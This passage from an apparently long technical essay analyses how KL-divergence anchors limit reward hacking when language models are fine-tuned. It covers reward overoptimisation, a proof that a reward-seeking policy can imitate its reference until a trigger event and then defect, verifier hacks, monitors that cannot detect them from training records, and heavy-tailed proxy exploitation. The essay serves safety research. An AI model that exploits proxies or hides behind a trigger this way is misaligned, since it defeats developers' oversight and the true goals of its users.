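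The per-token average can also hide a decisive change. Suppose an AI system writes a 1,000-token report on each loan application, and one token gives the decision. If the reference approves an application 1% of the time and the trained policy approves it 99% of the time, the divergence at that token is 4.5 nats. If nothing else changes, the average is only 0.0045 nats per token. A budget for the whole response counts the full 4.5 nats, although the policy may still use much of it early in a long episode.

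### Measuring where true reward peaks

A developer can instead choose the strength by experiment. The best-known study is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI. Asking people to grade every policy would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the true reward. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its judgements. They then optimised against the proxies, using best-of-n and reinforcement learning, and recorded the proxy and gold scores as the policy moved away from its starting point.

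As Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) recount in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the proxy reward kept rising while the gold reward rose to a peak and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues fitted these curves to the gold reward:

best-of-n: d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b log d)

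The coefficients a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Best-of-n peaks at d = a/(2b), or a²/(4b²) nats, and reinforcement learning peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). If a = 1 and b = 0.25, best-of-n peaks at 4 nats. Doubling b moves that peak to 1 nat. A limit that is safe for one reward model may therefore be far too high for a worse one.

Gao and colleagues also tested the KL penalty. At a given divergence from the reference model, the penalty raised the proxy reward but did not measurably raise the gold reward, so its effect resembled stopping training early. They warned that this result might be sensitive to the training settings. If it holds, the penalty helps by limiting how far the policy moves from the reference model, not by steering it towards better responses.

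Later studies found similar declines. Wang and colleagues cite one by Rafailov and colleagues (2024) on methods that train directly on human preferences, without a separate reward model. In their own experiments, Wang and colleagues compare methods by the highest gold reward each reaches on held-out prompts. Two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, reach 1.20 and 1.27. A method that maximises the worst-case reward over a set of possible reward errors reaches only 0.79, so too much pessimism can do more harm than the errors it guards against. The method Wang and colleagues propose, which minimises worst-case regret instead, reaches 1.43.

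These experiments suggest a way to set the anchor. A developer can train with a weak penalty, save the policy at intervals, have each version graded by better judges than the proxy, and set the budget before the point where those grades begin to fall. This works only if the judging detects the decline. Grades from a gold reward model that shares the proxy's blind spots would not fall, and a few hundred graded responses could easily miss a rare disaster.

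### Who still uses the penalty

Several developers of reasoning models have dropped the penalty. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) removed it because a model learning to reason at length is supposed to move far from where it started. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reported better stability and results without it. Removing it also meant the team didn't have to tune the penalty or run a reference model. Both teams trained on problems whose answers a program can check, so their success is weak evidence about training with rewards learned from human judgements.

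Wang and colleagues do use a learned reward, and they omit the penalty for a different reason. They argue that staying near the reference suppresses useful improvements while the policy still optimises the same flawed score, so they change the score instead. They still measure the KL divergence and use it to set how large an error in the score to allow for.

Practice therefore varies with the reward, and in *DeepSeek-V3.2* the penalty varies by domain within a single model. Most algorithms that omit the penalty still limit each update by clipping, which restricts how far a response's probability can move from its value under the policy that generated it. But small updates can add up, so clipping does not limit the total distance from the original model.

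## Testing the anchor against novel behaviour

A developer who has chosen a KL budget still needs to know which new behaviours it allows. No budget allows an action that the reference policy never takes, however large the reward.

Other limits on a policy can be less strict. Cohen and colleagues consider a cap on total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. Under a cap of 1%, a policy could take an otherwise forbidden action 1% of the time. They prove that such a cap raises the probability only of actions that maximise the proxy reward, even when the reference is perfectly trustworthy.

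Language models give every token some probability, so the anchor imposes a finite penalty on novel behaviour rather than an absolute ban. A policy that always gives one particular response y has a KL divergence of −log π0(y) nats from the reference, and β determines whether the reward outweighs the resulting penalty. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and the reference gives a response once in a million attempts. At β = 0.1, a reward of 1 multiplies the odds of that response by at most exp(10), or about 22,000, so the anchored policy gives it at most about 2% of the time. At β = 0.05, the factor is exp(20), and the policy can give the response 99.8% of the time. Halving β can therefore allow a behaviour that the anchor had ruled out in practice.

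### Does training stay within the base model's reach?

Since 2025, researchers have disputed whether reinforcement learning can teach a language model anything its starting model could not already do. They care mainly about capability, but a developer might hope that a trained policy will stay within what its starting model could do, even without a penalty. Most of the evidence comes from tasks whose answers a program can check. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If training only makes existing solutions more common, pass@1 should rise and pass@k for large k should stay about the same.

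Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that it can even fall. They trained a base model with 7 billion parameters on competition mathematics and tested it on held-out problems:

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

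A base model solved 23 of the 30 problems in a 2024 mathematics competition at least once. A trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the base model's successes, because Yue and colleagues read its solutions to 25 school-level problems that it rarely got right and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them.

Yue and colleagues had left out the KL penalty, so it did not cause the narrowing in the table. When they added one with a coefficient of 0.001, pass@1 hardly changed but pass@128 was much lower.

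Liu, Diao and colleagues argued in *ProRL* (2025) that longer training can let a model solve problems that the base model fails even after extensive sampling. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which shares four authors with *ProRL*, compared the ProRL models with their base model on individual questions, with up to 16,384 attempts at each. The second ProRL model solved 48 questions that the base model never solved, and failed 175 that the base model had solved. Both models solved another 2,388.

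Whether a base model seems unable to do something depends on how many attempts it gets. On one set of dice puzzles, the base model solved none with four attempts at each, 20% with 64 attempts and all of them with 8,192. The trained model solved 18% on the first try. After 8,192 failures on a question, a developer can be 95% confident only that the base model's chance of success is below about 1 in 2,700. If it is, a policy that always solved the question would be at least 7.9 nats from the base model on it. The distance could be much greater, or it could be within the 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues allowed when training a model to write cheerfully. A developer therefore can't use a long run of failures to show that a behaviour is out of an anchored policy's reach.

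Other researchers object that pass@k overstates what the base model can do. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) points out that a model given many attempts can succeed by chance when few answers are possible. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts a success only if the reasoning is also correct, and finds that trained models then do better than base models at every k. *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (2026) argues that an improved pass@k after training cannot prove that a model can still do everything its starting model could.

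The anchored objective does not itself cause a model to lose solutions. With a reward of 1 for correct responses and 0 for the rest, exponential tilting multiplies the probability of every correct response by the same factor, which is at least 1. Wu and colleagues prove that the exact optimum therefore can't have a lower pass@k than the reference at any k, so the losses must come from how training approaches the optimum.

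Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, describe one mechanism that keeps training near the base model. The algorithm GRPO scores each response against the average of a group of responses to the same prompt. If every response fails, each matches the average, and the prompt contributes nothing to learning. If the base model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts and each group has eight responses, fewer than one group in a thousand will contain a success. Cai and colleagues addressed this by fine-tuning on a few worked solutions from a stronger model before each round of reinforcement learning. This raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points relative to the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

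A model may still be able to complete solutions that it has stopped producing on its own. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) measured how training changed the probability of valid alternative solutions. Early in one run, the opening segment of such a solution lost 4.50 nats of log probability per token, while the later steps lost only 0.28. When the experimenters supplied a minimal opening late in training, the model completed the alternative solution 21% of the time, compared with 2% without one. A developer who tests only what a policy does unprompted could therefore conclude that training had removed a behaviour when it had only made the policy less likely to start it.

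Training can also lead a model to behaviour far from the reference model's through steps that are each fairly likely at the time. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) pretrained a small model on an artificial language with known rules for rewriting strings, one rule at a time. They then rewarded it only for reaching the right final symbol. The hardest problems were too long to solve one rule at a time within the 256-token limit. The pretrained model solved none of the 32 hardest in 1,024 attempts each, but after reinforcement learning it could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts. The model first got better at applying single rules, and later combined them into valid shortcuts that it reused across problems.

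Some results with ordinary language models are consistent with this. In *KARL* (2026), which trains agents to search for information, the best of two attempts by the trained model beat the best of 16 by its base model. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that reinforcement learning raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when it directly followed pretraining, but only sharpened the model's existing habits when fine-tuning came in between. Researchers disagree about the effect of longer training. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes that the range of solvable problems shrinks at first and may expand later. Wu and colleagues saw the reverse on two benchmarks, where early gains became losses by the end of training.

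With results this mixed, a developer shouldn't rely on the base model's repertoire to constrain a trained policy. An explicit anchor penalises the policy's whole distance from the base model, but only if the reference stays fixed. ProRL trained its models with a KL penalty and periodically reset the reference to a recent version of the policy. Training after each reset applies the exponential tilt again, so the first optimum is proportional to π0 exp(r/β), the second to π0 exp(2r/β), and so on. Ten rounds of full training at β = 1 therefore produce the same policy as one round at β = 0.1, even if every round looks well anchored.

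### Behaviour that the reference permits because it is unsure

Training a reference policy to imitate trustworthy people lowers KL(trusted||reference), where "trusted" is those people's policy. A developer wants KL(π||trusted) to be low, but keeping π close to the reference doesn't guarantee that, as the earlier example of the careful person and the imitator showed.

Cohen and colleagues prove how cheaply a policy can exploit this gap. Their imitator is an ideal predictor called a Solomonoff inductor, which considers every computer program that might be producing the demonstrator's actions. Before seeing any data, it gives each program a weight of 2^−L, where L is the program's length in bits. It then updates the weights by Bayes' rule. Let E be an event that has not happened yet. The proof has five steps:

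1. Take any program that predicts the demonstrator, and write a variant that behaves identically until E happens. After E, the variant searches for a policy with nearly the highest achievable proxy reward and follows it.
2. The variant is longer by at most Δ bits, which describe E, the reward function, the target level of reward and the search.
3. The variant's starting weight is therefore at least 2^−Δ times the original's.
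4. Until E happens, the two programs make the same predictions, so no amount of data can change the ratio of their weights.
5. When E happens, the variants together hold at least 2^−Δ of the total weight. The imitator then gives every sequence of actions at least 2^−Δ times the probability that the reward-seeking policy gives it.

The density ratio between the reward-seeking policy and the imitator is thus never above 2^Δ. The divergence is at most Δ log 2, or 0.69 nats for each extra bit. (The theorem as printed has the looser bound Δ/log 2.)

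This bound doesn't grow with how long the policy pursues reward after E. More training data helps only by including more of the simple events, so the policy has to wait for a more complicated one. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The trillionth time step could serve as E, because a short program can recognise it. Until E occurs, the policy can imitate the reference and use none of its budget.

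The practical threat depends on Δ. A budget of 20 nats is about 29 bits, and a program that searches through possible policies would be far longer than that in any ordinary programming language. The theorem therefore does not show that a general reward-seeker fits inside a budget of 10 or 20 nats. It is more worrying for budgets of several hundred nats, which a long episode can use up even at a low average per token.

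### An experiment with a silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a real language model, Mixtral-8x7B, which had learned only to predict text. They used it both to write the student's lines in a conversation and as the reference policy for an agent playing the teacher. For each student reply, the agent received a reward between 0 and 1, depending on how positive a sentiment classifier rated the reply. They designed the policy to stay within a total KL budget over each 256-token conversation, set at 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others.

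With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing back, and the classifier gave each empty reply a neutral 0.5. The agent also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation. With 10 nats, it could not reliably stay silent, but it used almost the whole budget trying.

Both agents used much of their budget in the first few replies, because the reference gives silence a higher probability once it has started. Suppose the reference gives a first empty reply a probability of 1%, a second 20%, a third 60% and every later one 95%. Twenty empty replies then use 7.6 nats of the budget. If every reply had a probability of 1%, they would use 92. A language model continues patterns in the text before it, so a policy that has used part of its budget to start a pattern needs little more to continue it.

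When GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts, it chose the original model over the 20-nat agent 89% of the time and over the 10-nat agent 85% of the time. It chose the 10-nat agent over the 20-nat agent 82% of the time. Doubling the conversation to 512 tokens under the same limit on total divergence halved the average divergence per token, but empty replies stayed about as frequent with 10 nats and became more frequent with 20. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should think in terms of total divergence rather than divergence per token.

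A KL divergence of ten nats is enough for an agent to always do something that the reference model does in one of 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher keeps answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence in even one of 22,000 real conversations. If they are right, the 10-nat agent diverged more from real people than from the reference model.

The experiment supports only part of the theory. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that silence is simple for reasons other than its high reward, so they have not confirmed that reward-seeking policies are simple in general. They report on six trained agents and discarded a seventh because it learned too little. The reference model was a raw text predictor, and fine-tuning it on good conversations might have made persistent silence much less likely.

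A neural reference can also have too little variance in unfamiliar situations. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, trained networks to imitate expert demonstrations, including a simulated robot hand opening a door. Away from the demonstrations, the variance of the networks' predicted actions fell towards zero. The KL penalty then became very large and pulled the new policy towards the networks' poor predictions. If two normal distributions have the same standard deviation σ and their means differ by 0.1, their KL divergence is 0.1²/(2σ²). This is 0.5 nats when σ is 0.1 and 5,000 nats when σ is 0.001.

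Rudner and colleagues switched to a reference whose uncertainty grows with distance from the demonstrations, and the robots learned much better. The new reference loosens the anchor in unfamiliar states, which helps when the reward is right but otherwise gives a reward-seeking policy the freedom that worries Cohen and colleagues.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator as the reference policy. It keeps every model of the demonstrator that still has substantial weight after the data, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models gives it. The result usually adds up to less than 1, and the imitator asks a person for help with the remaining probability. Suppose two equally weighted models remain:

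| Action | Model A | Model B | Ordinary Bayesian average | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 70% | 60% | 65% | 60% |
| Stop | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Bypass a safety check | 0% | 10% | 5% | 0% |
| Ask for help | – | – | – | 10% |

A policy anchored to the Bayesian average could bypass the check every time at a divergence of 3.0 nats, but one anchored to the pessimistic imitator could never bypass it at a finite divergence.

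If the demonstrator's true policy is among the models that remain, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does. A policy's divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the demonstrator, so a limit on the first also limits the second. With a low enough threshold for keeping models, this holds at every step with a probability as close to 1 as the developer likes. But the true policy must be in the original collection of models, so the guarantee, like the economists' sets, does not cover possibilities nobody has conceived of.

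Asking for help takes up human attention. Cohen and colleagues cite a proof that the cubed probabilities of asking for help have a finite sum over all time. The probabilities must therefore shrink, but perhaps slowly. For example, a probability of t^−0.4 at step t would satisfy the condition and imply about 6,600 requests in the first million steps. Lowering the threshold for keeping models makes the guarantee safer, but it also keeps more models that can disagree, which leads to more requests.

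Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of this imitator for a large language model. A group of separately trained models could stand in for the full set, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible, because the group might leave out the model that matters. They also accept that anchoring an AI system to what people might do could keep it from surpassing people.

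### Familiar actions in unfamiliar situations

Even if a reference policy copies a trusted person's habits perfectly, an agent that repeats some of those habits slightly more often can end up in new places. Suppose the reference policy moves a robot one step left or right along a corridor with equal probability, and a trained policy moves it right 60% of the time. The trained policy's divergence from the reference is 0.02 nats per step. After 100 steps, the chance of being at least 20 steps to the right of the start is 2.8% under the reference and 54% under the trained policy. After 1,000 steps, the chance of being at least 200 steps to the right is less than one in a billion under the reference and about one half under the trained policy.

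A limit on the total divergence of the policies' actions would catch this drift, whereas a limit of 0.02 nats per step would allow it to continue indefinitely. The environment responds in the same way to both policies, so the divergence between the places they end up cannot exceed the total divergence of their actions. At 0.02 nats per step, that total is 2 nats after 100 steps and 20 after 1,000.

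But even the total can be a poor guide to how much has changed. Suppose the reference opens a safety gate 5% of the time, when a technician needs access. A policy that always opens it diverges by 3.0 nats, and may then behave just like the reference in an area where the reference has rarely been. Another policy writes a report of 200 sentences, each of which the reference would phrase in one of two equivalent, equally likely ways. Always choosing the first phrasing diverges by 139 nats and changes nothing that matters. A penalty on actions therefore treats the rewording as a change 46 times larger than opening the gate.

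A developer can instead penalise changes in occupancy, which is the share of time that a policy spends in each state. If the states record the gate's position but not the wording of the report, this penalty would be zero for the second policy and positive for the first. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan develop the idea in *Correlated Proxies* (2024). They assume that the proxy correlates with the true reward on the states and actions that the reference policy visits, and prove a lower bound on true reward that depends on the chi-squared divergence, rather than the KL divergence, between the occupancies of the trained policy and the reference policy. In their tests on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose management and language model training, penalties on occupancy were better than penalties on actions at preventing policies from exploiting the proxy.

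Traffic control shows why states can be more informative than actions. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) gives the example of a reward for average speed, which can lead self-driving cars to block a motorway's on-ramps. Every car brakes now and then, so braking on a ramp is not unusual, but ordinary driving almost never produces a state in which the ramp stays blocked all day.

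Occupancy is harder to measure than action probabilities, which a language model already computes for every token. A developer has to estimate occupancy from samples, and samples miss rare states. The developer also has to decide what counts as a state. If a language model's state is the whole text so far, every rewording leads to a new state, and a penalty on the finished texts equals the total penalty on tokens. Measuring states also doesn't improve a bad reference. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues work on problems where no high-performing reference is available, and they correct the reward instead.

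These penalties cover only the situations where the developer applies them, and rare situations add little to the average. If one training prompt in 10,000 asks about doses of medicine, a divergence of 50 nats on those prompts adds only 0.005 nats. A type of prompt that never appears in training adds nothing, even though training changes parameters that also affect the model's answers to such prompts.

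The developer can measure the divergence on new prompts without a reward signal, by sampling responses from the trained policy and comparing their probabilities under the policy and the reference model. A high divergence is a reason to look more closely, but a low one shows only that the policy still answers as the reference would, and the reference may have no good basis for its answers to those prompts.

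## Testing the anchor against tail outcomes

A policy with low divergence from its reference can still do harm through rare outcomes. Training may make a disaster more likely, or a few extreme scores may dominate the average that training maximises. A KL budget always limits how likely a rare event can become, though often loosely. It limits how much extreme scores can affect the average only if the scores have light tails.

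### How likely a rare event can become

Let E be any set of outcomes, such as all responses that delete a user's files. Write q for its probability under the reference policy and p for its probability under the trained one. Sorting outcomes into just two groups, E and everything else, cannot increase the divergence, so

p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log[(1 − p)/(1 − q)] ≤ KL

The parts of the left side that contain only p add up to at least −log 2. The term −(1 − p) log(1 − q) is never negative, so dropping it keeps the inequality true. What remains is p log(1/q) − log 2 ≤ KL, or

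π(E) ≤ (KL + log 2) / log(1/π0(E))

The first inequality also gives the exact maximum. A policy reaches it by making every outcome in E more likely by the same factor and otherwise behaving like the reference.

| Reference probability | KL budget (nats) | Limit from the formula | Exact maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | 11% | 3.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | none | 100% |
| 1 in a million | 0.1 | 6% | 1.2% |
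| 1 in a million | 10 | 77% | 76% |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.1 | 2.9% | 0.5% |
| 1 in a trillion | 10 | 39% | 39% |

The reference probability enters only through its logarithm, so with a budget of 10 nats, an event that starts out a million times rarer than another can still become about half as likely as the other. Even a budget of 0.1 nats allows a one-in-a-million event to become 12,000 times more common. To keep every one-in-a-million event below one in 1,000, a developer would need a budget of about 0.006 nats. Ziegler and colleagues used budgets of 6 and 10 nats, which are at least a thousand times larger.

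The developer also has to know how likely a disaster is under the reference model. After 3,000 responses without a disaster, that probability could still plausibly be 0.1%, and a budget of 6.9 nats would then be enough to make the disaster certain.

### Wrong answers that a checking program accepts

The reward encourages some of the events that a developer fears. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) study training in which a program accepts or rejects each response. They define a hack as a wrong response that the program accepts, and show that a KL penalty limits how far the probability of a hack can move. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, the change is at most √(KL/2).

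If training starts at the reference and follows the exact gradient of the anchored objective, the divergence never exceeds (1 − a)/β, where a is the share of responses that the program accepts at the start. With a = 40% and β = 1, the limit is 0.6 nats, and by Pinsker's inequality the probability of a hack can change by at most 55 percentage points. With β = 0.1, the limit is 6 nats, which is too large for Pinsker's inequality to limit the change at all. For rare hacks, the earlier formula gives a much tighter limit. At 0.1 nats, Pinsker's inequality allows a change of 22 percentage points, but the earlier formula shows that a hack with a one-in-a-million probability under the reference can reach at most 1.2%.

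Neither formula determines whether hacks become more or less common. Moya and colleagues prove that nothing recorded during training can settle this either, unless someone adds information about which answers are right. Suppose the accepted responses fall into two groups, one correct and the other made up of hacks. The program gives the same rewards whichever group is the correct one, so training takes the same course and leaves the same record of prompts, responses, rewards and gradients. A monitor that sees only this record must therefore give the same answer in both cases, and it will be wrong in one of them.

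The same argument applies to any correction calculated from the record, including a KL penalty. If an update makes hacks rarer without making correct answers rarer in one case, it makes correct answers rarer without making hacks rarer in the other. The proof assumes that the monitor knows nothing else about the task, so it doesn't apply to someone who can read an answer and see that it is wrong.

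In one experiment by Moya and colleagues, a small language model had to replace digits according to given rules. The grading program checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with a wrong beginning and a correct ending, so the model could hack the grader by copying the hint. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% hacks and 40% rejected answers, and then ran 20 rounds of reinforcement learning. On test prompts, the program accepted 99.4% of the final model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct.

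This does not follow from the formula for the best anchored policy. The formula multiplies the probabilities of correct answers and hacks by the same factor, because they have the same reward, so their ratio on each prompt does not change. In practice, a network's parameters affect many responses at once, and an update that favours correct answers over rejected ones can favour hacks even more. When the researchers audited a random quarter of the accepted answers and used the results to correct the updates, the final model got 95.2% right.

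### How far extreme scores can raise an average

A probability cannot exceed 1, but a score may have no upper limit. Kwa and colleagues ask how much a policy can raise its average score on a small KL budget. They prove that if the scores of the reference policy's responses are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, there is no limit. For any target, however high, and any budget, however small, some distribution has a mean above the target and a divergence within the budget. The proof constructs one:

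1. Choose a high threshold t, and let S(t) be the reference probability of a score above it.
2. Scale up the probabilities of all scores above t until they total c/t, where c is a fixed number, and scale down the rest to compensate.
3. This moves a probability of about c/t upwards by at least t, so the mean rises by about c or more.
4. The divergence is at most about (c/t) log(1/S(t)).
5. With a heavy tail, log(1/S(t)) eventually falls below any fixed multiple of t, however small. Raising t therefore brings the divergence as close to zero as desired, while the mean still rises by about c.

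Suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t² for every t from 1 upwards. The mean score is 2, and the scores above any threshold t average 2t. Raising the total probability above t to 10/t then adds about 20 to the mean:

| Threshold t | Reference probability of exceeding t | New probability | Divergence (nats) | Rise in the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻² | 0.082 | 20 |
| 1 million | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁵ | 0.00015 | 20 |
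| 1 billion | 10⁻¹⁸ | 10⁻⁸ | 0.00000022 | 20 |

Best-of-16 selection, by comparison, uses 1.8 nats and raises the mean from 2 to only about 7, because it cannot make any response more than 16 times as likely.

Light tails do impose a limit. For any β, no policy's value on the anchored objective exceeds F(β) = β log E₀[exp(r/β)], so its expected reward is at most F(β) + β KL. If F(β) is finite for even one β, a KL budget caps the expected reward. For normally distributed scores with standard deviation σ, F(β) is the mean plus σ²/(2β). Choosing the β that gives the lowest cap shows that the mean can rise by at most

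σ√(2 KL)

A divergence of 0.00015 nats then allows a rise of 0.017 standard deviations, and one of 10 nats allows a rise of 4.5 standard deviations. With heavy-tailed scores, F(β) is infinite for every β, so the inequality doesn't limit the rise.

Kwa and colleagues extend the result from distributions of scores to language models. They multiply each response's probability by a factor that depends only on its score, so the divergence between the policies equals the divergence between their score distributions. A language model can produce any such distribution over texts because it can set the probability of each token given the tokens before it.

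Kwa and colleagues write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed and the true reward is light-tailed, a sequence of policies can earn more and more proxy reward while diverging less and less from the reference model. Their true reward then approaches the reference model's, because it is light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

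The name overstates the result, because the optimisation leaves these policies about as good as the reference. For a disaster, the true losses must also have a heavy tail, and the proxy must give high scores to the responses that cause them. If every response that scores above a million in the example causes a true loss equal to its score, a divergence of 0.00015 nats lowers the true average by about 20.

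### What light tails guarantee

Kwa and colleagues prove a more favourable theorem for light tails. Weakening the anchor raises the expected true reward without limit if, under the reference, the true reward has no upper limit, it is independent of the error, and both have tails light enough for a best policy to exist at every β.

The anchored policy reweights each response by exp(r/β), where the proxy reward r is the true reward plus an error. This weight is the product of one factor for the true reward and another for the error. If the true reward and the error are independent, the error's factor doesn't affect the distribution of the true reward, which is tilted upwards as it would be if the proxy had no error.

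The error still uses up the budget. Suppose the true reward and the error are both normal, with standard deviations of 1 and 10. A policy that uses 10 nats of the budget raises the true reward by 0.45. With no error, the same 10 nats would raise it by 4.5.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent of the true reward, and weaker conditions that seem sufficient don't guarantee that the true reward keeps growing as β falls. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the true reward is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 when the true reward lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The proxy is right on average at every level of true reward, and all the tails are light. But the highest proxy scores come mostly from mediocre responses with large errors. As β falls, the expected proxy reward grows without limit while the expected true reward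 levels off at 1.

Dependence of this kind may explain why the gold reward peaked and then fell in the experiments of Gao, Schulman and Hilton. Kwa and colleagues found light tails in the reward models they tested, and with light tails and independent errors, the gold reward should not have fallen. They think the features that produce large errors probably also make responses worse. In the earlier three-answer example, the harm also came from a single badly overrated answer, without any heavy tail.

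Heavy tails can also cause trouble when KL divergence isn't used. Kwa and colleagues consider a system that picks a random response from those scoring above a threshold. If the error in the score is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true reward of the accepted responses returns to the reference's average as the threshold rises, because a very high score then almost always comes from a very large error.

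### Measured tails of reward models

A reward model that scores texts of limited length can give only finitely many scores, so their distribution cannot be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. In practice, it matters whether the distribution looks heavy-tailed over the range of scores that training can reach.

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They gave both models 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and gave the larger one 16,000 responses written by a chat model. The smaller model's scores for random tokens looked roughly normal, and so did the larger model's scores for the chat model's responses. The larger model's scores for random tokens had a heavier tail than a normal distribution, but it was unclear from the plots whether the tail was also heavier than exponential.

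Random samples reveal little about events rarer than one in several thousand, so the researchers also searched for high-scoring text directly. The algorithm they used, developed to find adversarial prompts, repeatedly swaps tokens to raise the score. The best sequence scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the chat model, which gave that sequence a log probability of about −1,340.

Suppose a policy produces this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like the chat model. Its divergence is about 0.01 × (1,340 + log 0.01) = 13.35 nats, and its average score rises by only 0.019. Picking the best of 1.7 million ordinary responses would produce the same divergence. For this reward model, the extreme text the search found does not threaten an anchored policy.

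A developer can apply the same test to any extreme response by dividing its score advantage by the negative logarithm of its reference probability. If β is above the result, always producing that response is worse than staying at the reference. The sequence above gains 1.9 points for 1,340 nats, or 0.0014 points per nat. A response that gains a million points and has a reference probability of one in a trillion gains 36,000 points per nat, and no ordinary β is that high.

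The calculation for a single text can overstate the anchor's strength, because other texts may score highly through the same flaw. If 10¹⁰⁰ sequences, all equally likely under the reference model, received the high score, a policy could spread its probability across them and reduce the divergence needed for each appearance of a high-scoring text by 230 nats. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger search might find a heavier tail, since there are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences.

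### Whether training finds such policies

Training may not reach a harmful policy even if a theorem proves that one exists within a budget. A response with a probability of one in a trillion has only about a one-in-a-million chance of appearing among a million training samples. If it did appear, its score of a million would stand out in the training logs, provided that someone had set an alert for such scores.

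The alarm matters because people who read ordinary samples would probably see nothing wrong. In the power-law example, the policy with a divergence of 0.00015 nats gives an extreme response once in 100,000 attempts. Someone who reads 1,000 of its responses has a 1% chance of seeing one.

The form of the anchor also affects training. With a fixed penalty and an unbounded heavy-tailed proxy, the objective has no maximum. Kwa and colleagues think the proxy reward and the divergence would then probably both grow, which could let the true reward grow too. They are more pessimistic about capping the divergence or adjusting β to hold it at a target.

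In their argument, a policy can adjust the quality of its normal responses, how often it exploits the proxy, and how extreme each exploit is. Once exploits supply most of the proxy reward, lowering the quality of normal responses frees some of the budget and reduces the total reward only slightly, while exploiting less often would reduce it much more. They therefore expect the quality of normal responses to fall back to about the reference's level.

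Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, tested heavy-tailed rewards in actual training. They note that common open reward models seem to have roughly light tails on familiar prompts, so they made the tails heavier artificially. They took scores from a small reward model and raised the size of each score to a power of 1, 6, 8 or 10 while keeping its sign, which preserves the ranking of the responses. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on these scores and evaluated the results with a larger reward model that they hadn't used in training.

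With the higher powers and a KL penalty, the training score generally kept rising as the policy moved away from the reference, but the larger model's score rose and then collapsed. It did not collapse when the researchers replaced KL divergence with measures that penalise large density ratios more heavily.

But raising the scores to a power changes their size as well as the shape of the tail. A score of 2 becomes 256 when raised to the eighth power, while β stayed at 1, so the anchor on high-scoring responses was probably weaker too. This may explain part of the collapse.

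In a second experiment, the extreme scores came from the reward model itself. Zhang and colleagues trained a policy to attack an 8-billion-parameter reward model by passing it raw token IDs. Such attacks can earn high scores with nonsensical text. Under a KL penalty, the upper tail of the scores grew heavier than a normal distribution's. The attacked model's score kept rising as divergence increased, while a separate reward model's score rose and then fell.

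The attack is artificial, because the reward model was not given the prompt, and it interpreted the policy's token IDs using a different vocabulary. But it shows that optimisation can push a policy to extreme scores that a sample of ordinary responses would not reveal.

These measurements all concern models that score text. Agents that act in the world may face much heavier-tailed rewards, as in Kwa and colleagues' trading example. Clipping the reward to a fixed range removes the heavy tail from the proxy, but it also hides large gains and losses from the agent. Suppose a trade earns 1 with probability 99.9% and loses 10,000 otherwise. On average it loses about 9, but if the developer clips rewards to between −1 and 1, it appears to gain 0.998. A checking program that returns only 0 or 1 has the same weakness, because a response that passes the tests and later destroys a database earns the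 same reward as one that passes and does no harm.

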